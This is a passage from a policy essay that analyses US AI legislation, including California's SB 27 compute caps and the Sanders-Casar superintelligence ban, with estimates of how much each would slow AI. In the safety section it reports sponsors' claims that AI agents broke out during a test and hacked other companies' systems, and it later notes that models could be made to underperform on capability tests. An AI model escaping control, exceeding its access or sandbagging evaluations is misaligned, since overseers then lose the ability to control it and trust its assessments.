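Future state laws could matter much more. California's SB 27, introduced on 8 December, would cap the share of compute that the largest companies use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model in that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, think it could delay AI by about a year on quite optimistic assumptions (*Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so the state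 could slow much of the country's frontier AI development by itself.

The bill doesn't yet set the level of the cap. If the cap made a company cut research from 60 to 30 per cent of its compute, the 18-month stretch would take about 22 months by Gan's square-root formula. The cap would have to be about 9 per cent to cause a full year's delay without the waiting period.

Companies might also find ways around the bill. Lifland and colleagues note that both limits exempt models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and that a newly trained model below that threshold can probably beat older, larger ones. The bill doesn't require independent checks on how companies report their compute until October 2028, 18 months after the cap would begin.

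To use invented figures, if SB 27 had a 10 per cent chance of becoming law and would delay AI by four months, a moratorium that blocked it would bring AI forward by 12 days on average. The American programme of data centres and electricity saves a little under a month by the earlier estimate. Blocking state laws may therefore be the most accelerationist of these policies in intent, since its main purpose is to remove restraints, but it may affect the pace of AI less than power or chips do. Its effect could be larger if several states became likely to pass strict limits on research.

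### What the superintelligence bill would do

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as either AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition also covers a system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The bill would ban developing or deploying either kind.

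The bill also bans any system with any of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three of them: helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the list also includes getting around restrictions to hack into computers, and automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

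The pause would begin at once and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Ten thousand H100 chips can do that much computing in about a month, so the pause would reach well beyond the few most capable models. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

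### The safety argument

The sponsors argue that AI companies are losing control of their products and know it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out during the July test. It says Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their AI hacked into other companies' systems. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards. Sanders and Casar want the law to hold the companies to such promises, and Casar told reporters that no other industry sets safety rules based on its own tolerance for risk.

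A ban on superintelligence is useful only if it comes before the harm, because people might not get a second chance with a system able to take power from them. Some employees of AI companies find this convincing. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Employees who support the bill are arguing against their own financial interest. The bill's sponsors have a political interest in the issue, which Cappelletti expects to feature in the 2028 presidential campaign.

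Some people who fear advanced AI do not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that a more measured approach was necessary. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban that binds only the United States.

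Sanders replies to the second point by citing Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. That treaty bound both countries at once. The bill would make international agreements an aim of American policy, but its pause would begin without waiting for one.

### Whether it would ban today's AI

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw systems people already use. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is one of the traits it bans. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. It punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

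The objection is right about the wording that Reason quotes. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and hopes that AI will lead to medical breakthroughs. But under a literal reading, a hospital that runs a model capable of deceiving people would possess a banned system. The sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might let companies repair existing models. Some capabilities would be hard to remove, because a coding agent uses much the same skills to write software for a bank as to write software that trains a new model.

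Congress could fix much of this by setting a measurable level for each trait. For example, the law could cover only models that complete a given share of long research tasks without help, a share OpenAI already estimates for its own agents. Someone would still have to choose the level, and companies would have a reason to make their models do badly on the test.

In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, and thought some Republicans might support it. He pointed to the broader bill when asked how the narrower one would work. Reason notes that the broader bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

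A ban on AI help with AI research could still slow development considerably. METR attributed 80 per cent of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. Without that contribution, the pace would fall from 2 to 1.2 times the old rate, a cut of 40 per cent. If AI accounts for less than half of the increase, as Tadepalli argues, the cut would be under 25 per cent. In either case, the cut would grow as AI took over more of the research.

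### Power over compute

A halt also needs someone to enforce it. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, a blogger who advised the federal government on chip export controls, fears that anyone with enough control over the world's compute to stop AI development could use it to establish permanent authoritarian rule. The blogger thinks the danger is greatest when democracy is already weakening, and that such a future could be worse than extinction if it brought vast suffering.

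Monitoring AI chips would intrude on privacy more than governments' existing monitoring of uranium does, thedavidsj argues, although supporters of strict controls often compare the two. Uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track it without watching anyone who uses the electricity. AI chips do countless kinds of work, so inspectors would have to look at what people do with them. After months of searching, thedavidsj found no technical method that would block only the dangerous uses and leave everyone else's privacy intact.

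This objection applies only partly to the Sanders bill, because inspectors would at first need to supervise mainly the companies that can afford very large training runs. But the compute needed to train a given model is falling. If better methods halve it every eight months, the rate Egan cites, a model that takes 10,000 chips for a month today will take about 160 chips for a month in four years. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of businesses and universities, and a permanent ban would need more surveillance each year.

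The department would also have great power from its first day, because its head would sit in the president's cabinet and decide which companies could build advanced AI. Charters would make it easier to punish a company for its views, as a federal judge found the Trump administration had done to Anthropic. An independent commission whose members serve fixed terms would reduce the danger. But leaving AI unregulated has a similar risk, because a company that develops superintelligence first might gain more power than any regulator.

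### How much the ban would slow AI

If Congress passed the bill, the pause would probably be long. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. A Department of Artificial Intelligence that took as long would keep the pause in place for two and a half years. A later Congress could extend the pause indefinitely by refusing to fund the department's staff.

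The delay to AI worldwide would be shorter than that. Chinese laboratories could continue, though with no new American models to learn from. Unless the ban on precursor traits stopped them, American researchers could run experiments below the 10²⁵ threshold, as Anthropic's researchers can while its training run is postponed.

The bill is very unlikely to pass soon. Cappelletti reports that its chances were poor in the Republican-controlled Congress, and overriding a veto by Trump would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If the chance of passage were 1 per cent, a figure chosen for illustration, a 30-month pause would delay AI by at most nine days on average. The bill may have more effect by making milder laws look moderate.

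Sanders has also proposed slowing AI more directly. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the bill would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect people from AI risks.

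If compute stopped growing on the first day of Gan's 18-month period and nothing else changed, the same progress would take nearly 32 months. A real moratorium would have less effect, since companies could build abroad or move chips from serving customers to research. It would also be costly, and Reason's *AI relies on data centers* (2026) argues that customers would lose as well as owners, because AI companies earn money by selling people services worth more than their price.

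### What each camp would have governments do

Few people hold every position in one column of the table below. The Trump administration takes the accelerationist view of state laws but restricts some chip exports, and the Institute for Progress wants both pacing and more electricity for AI. Proposals for pacing rarely discuss the armed forces, so the pacing entry on military use is based on Anthropic's terms of use.

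| | Accelerationist | Competitiveness-minded | Pacing | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | As much as possible, with no limits on research | More than any rival country has | Caps on research use or waits between models, with more for customers and safety | No training above 10²⁵ operations until a new department sets rules |
| **Energy** | Build quickly and waive environmental rules | Faster permits and grid connections | More supply, provided that research stays within limits | No new AI data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law |
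| **Military use** | Rapid adoption, with no limits set by suppliers | Enough adoption to stay ahead of China | No fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans | Treaties to stop every country from building superintelligence |
| **Exports** | Few limits on sales | Sales to allies and limits on China | Tight controls on China, to gain time for a slowdown | No advanced chips for countries without AI safety laws |
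| **Regulation** | No state laws and little federal law | Light national rules | Compulsory evaluators, waiting periods and capability thresholds | Charters, approval before release and prison for violators |
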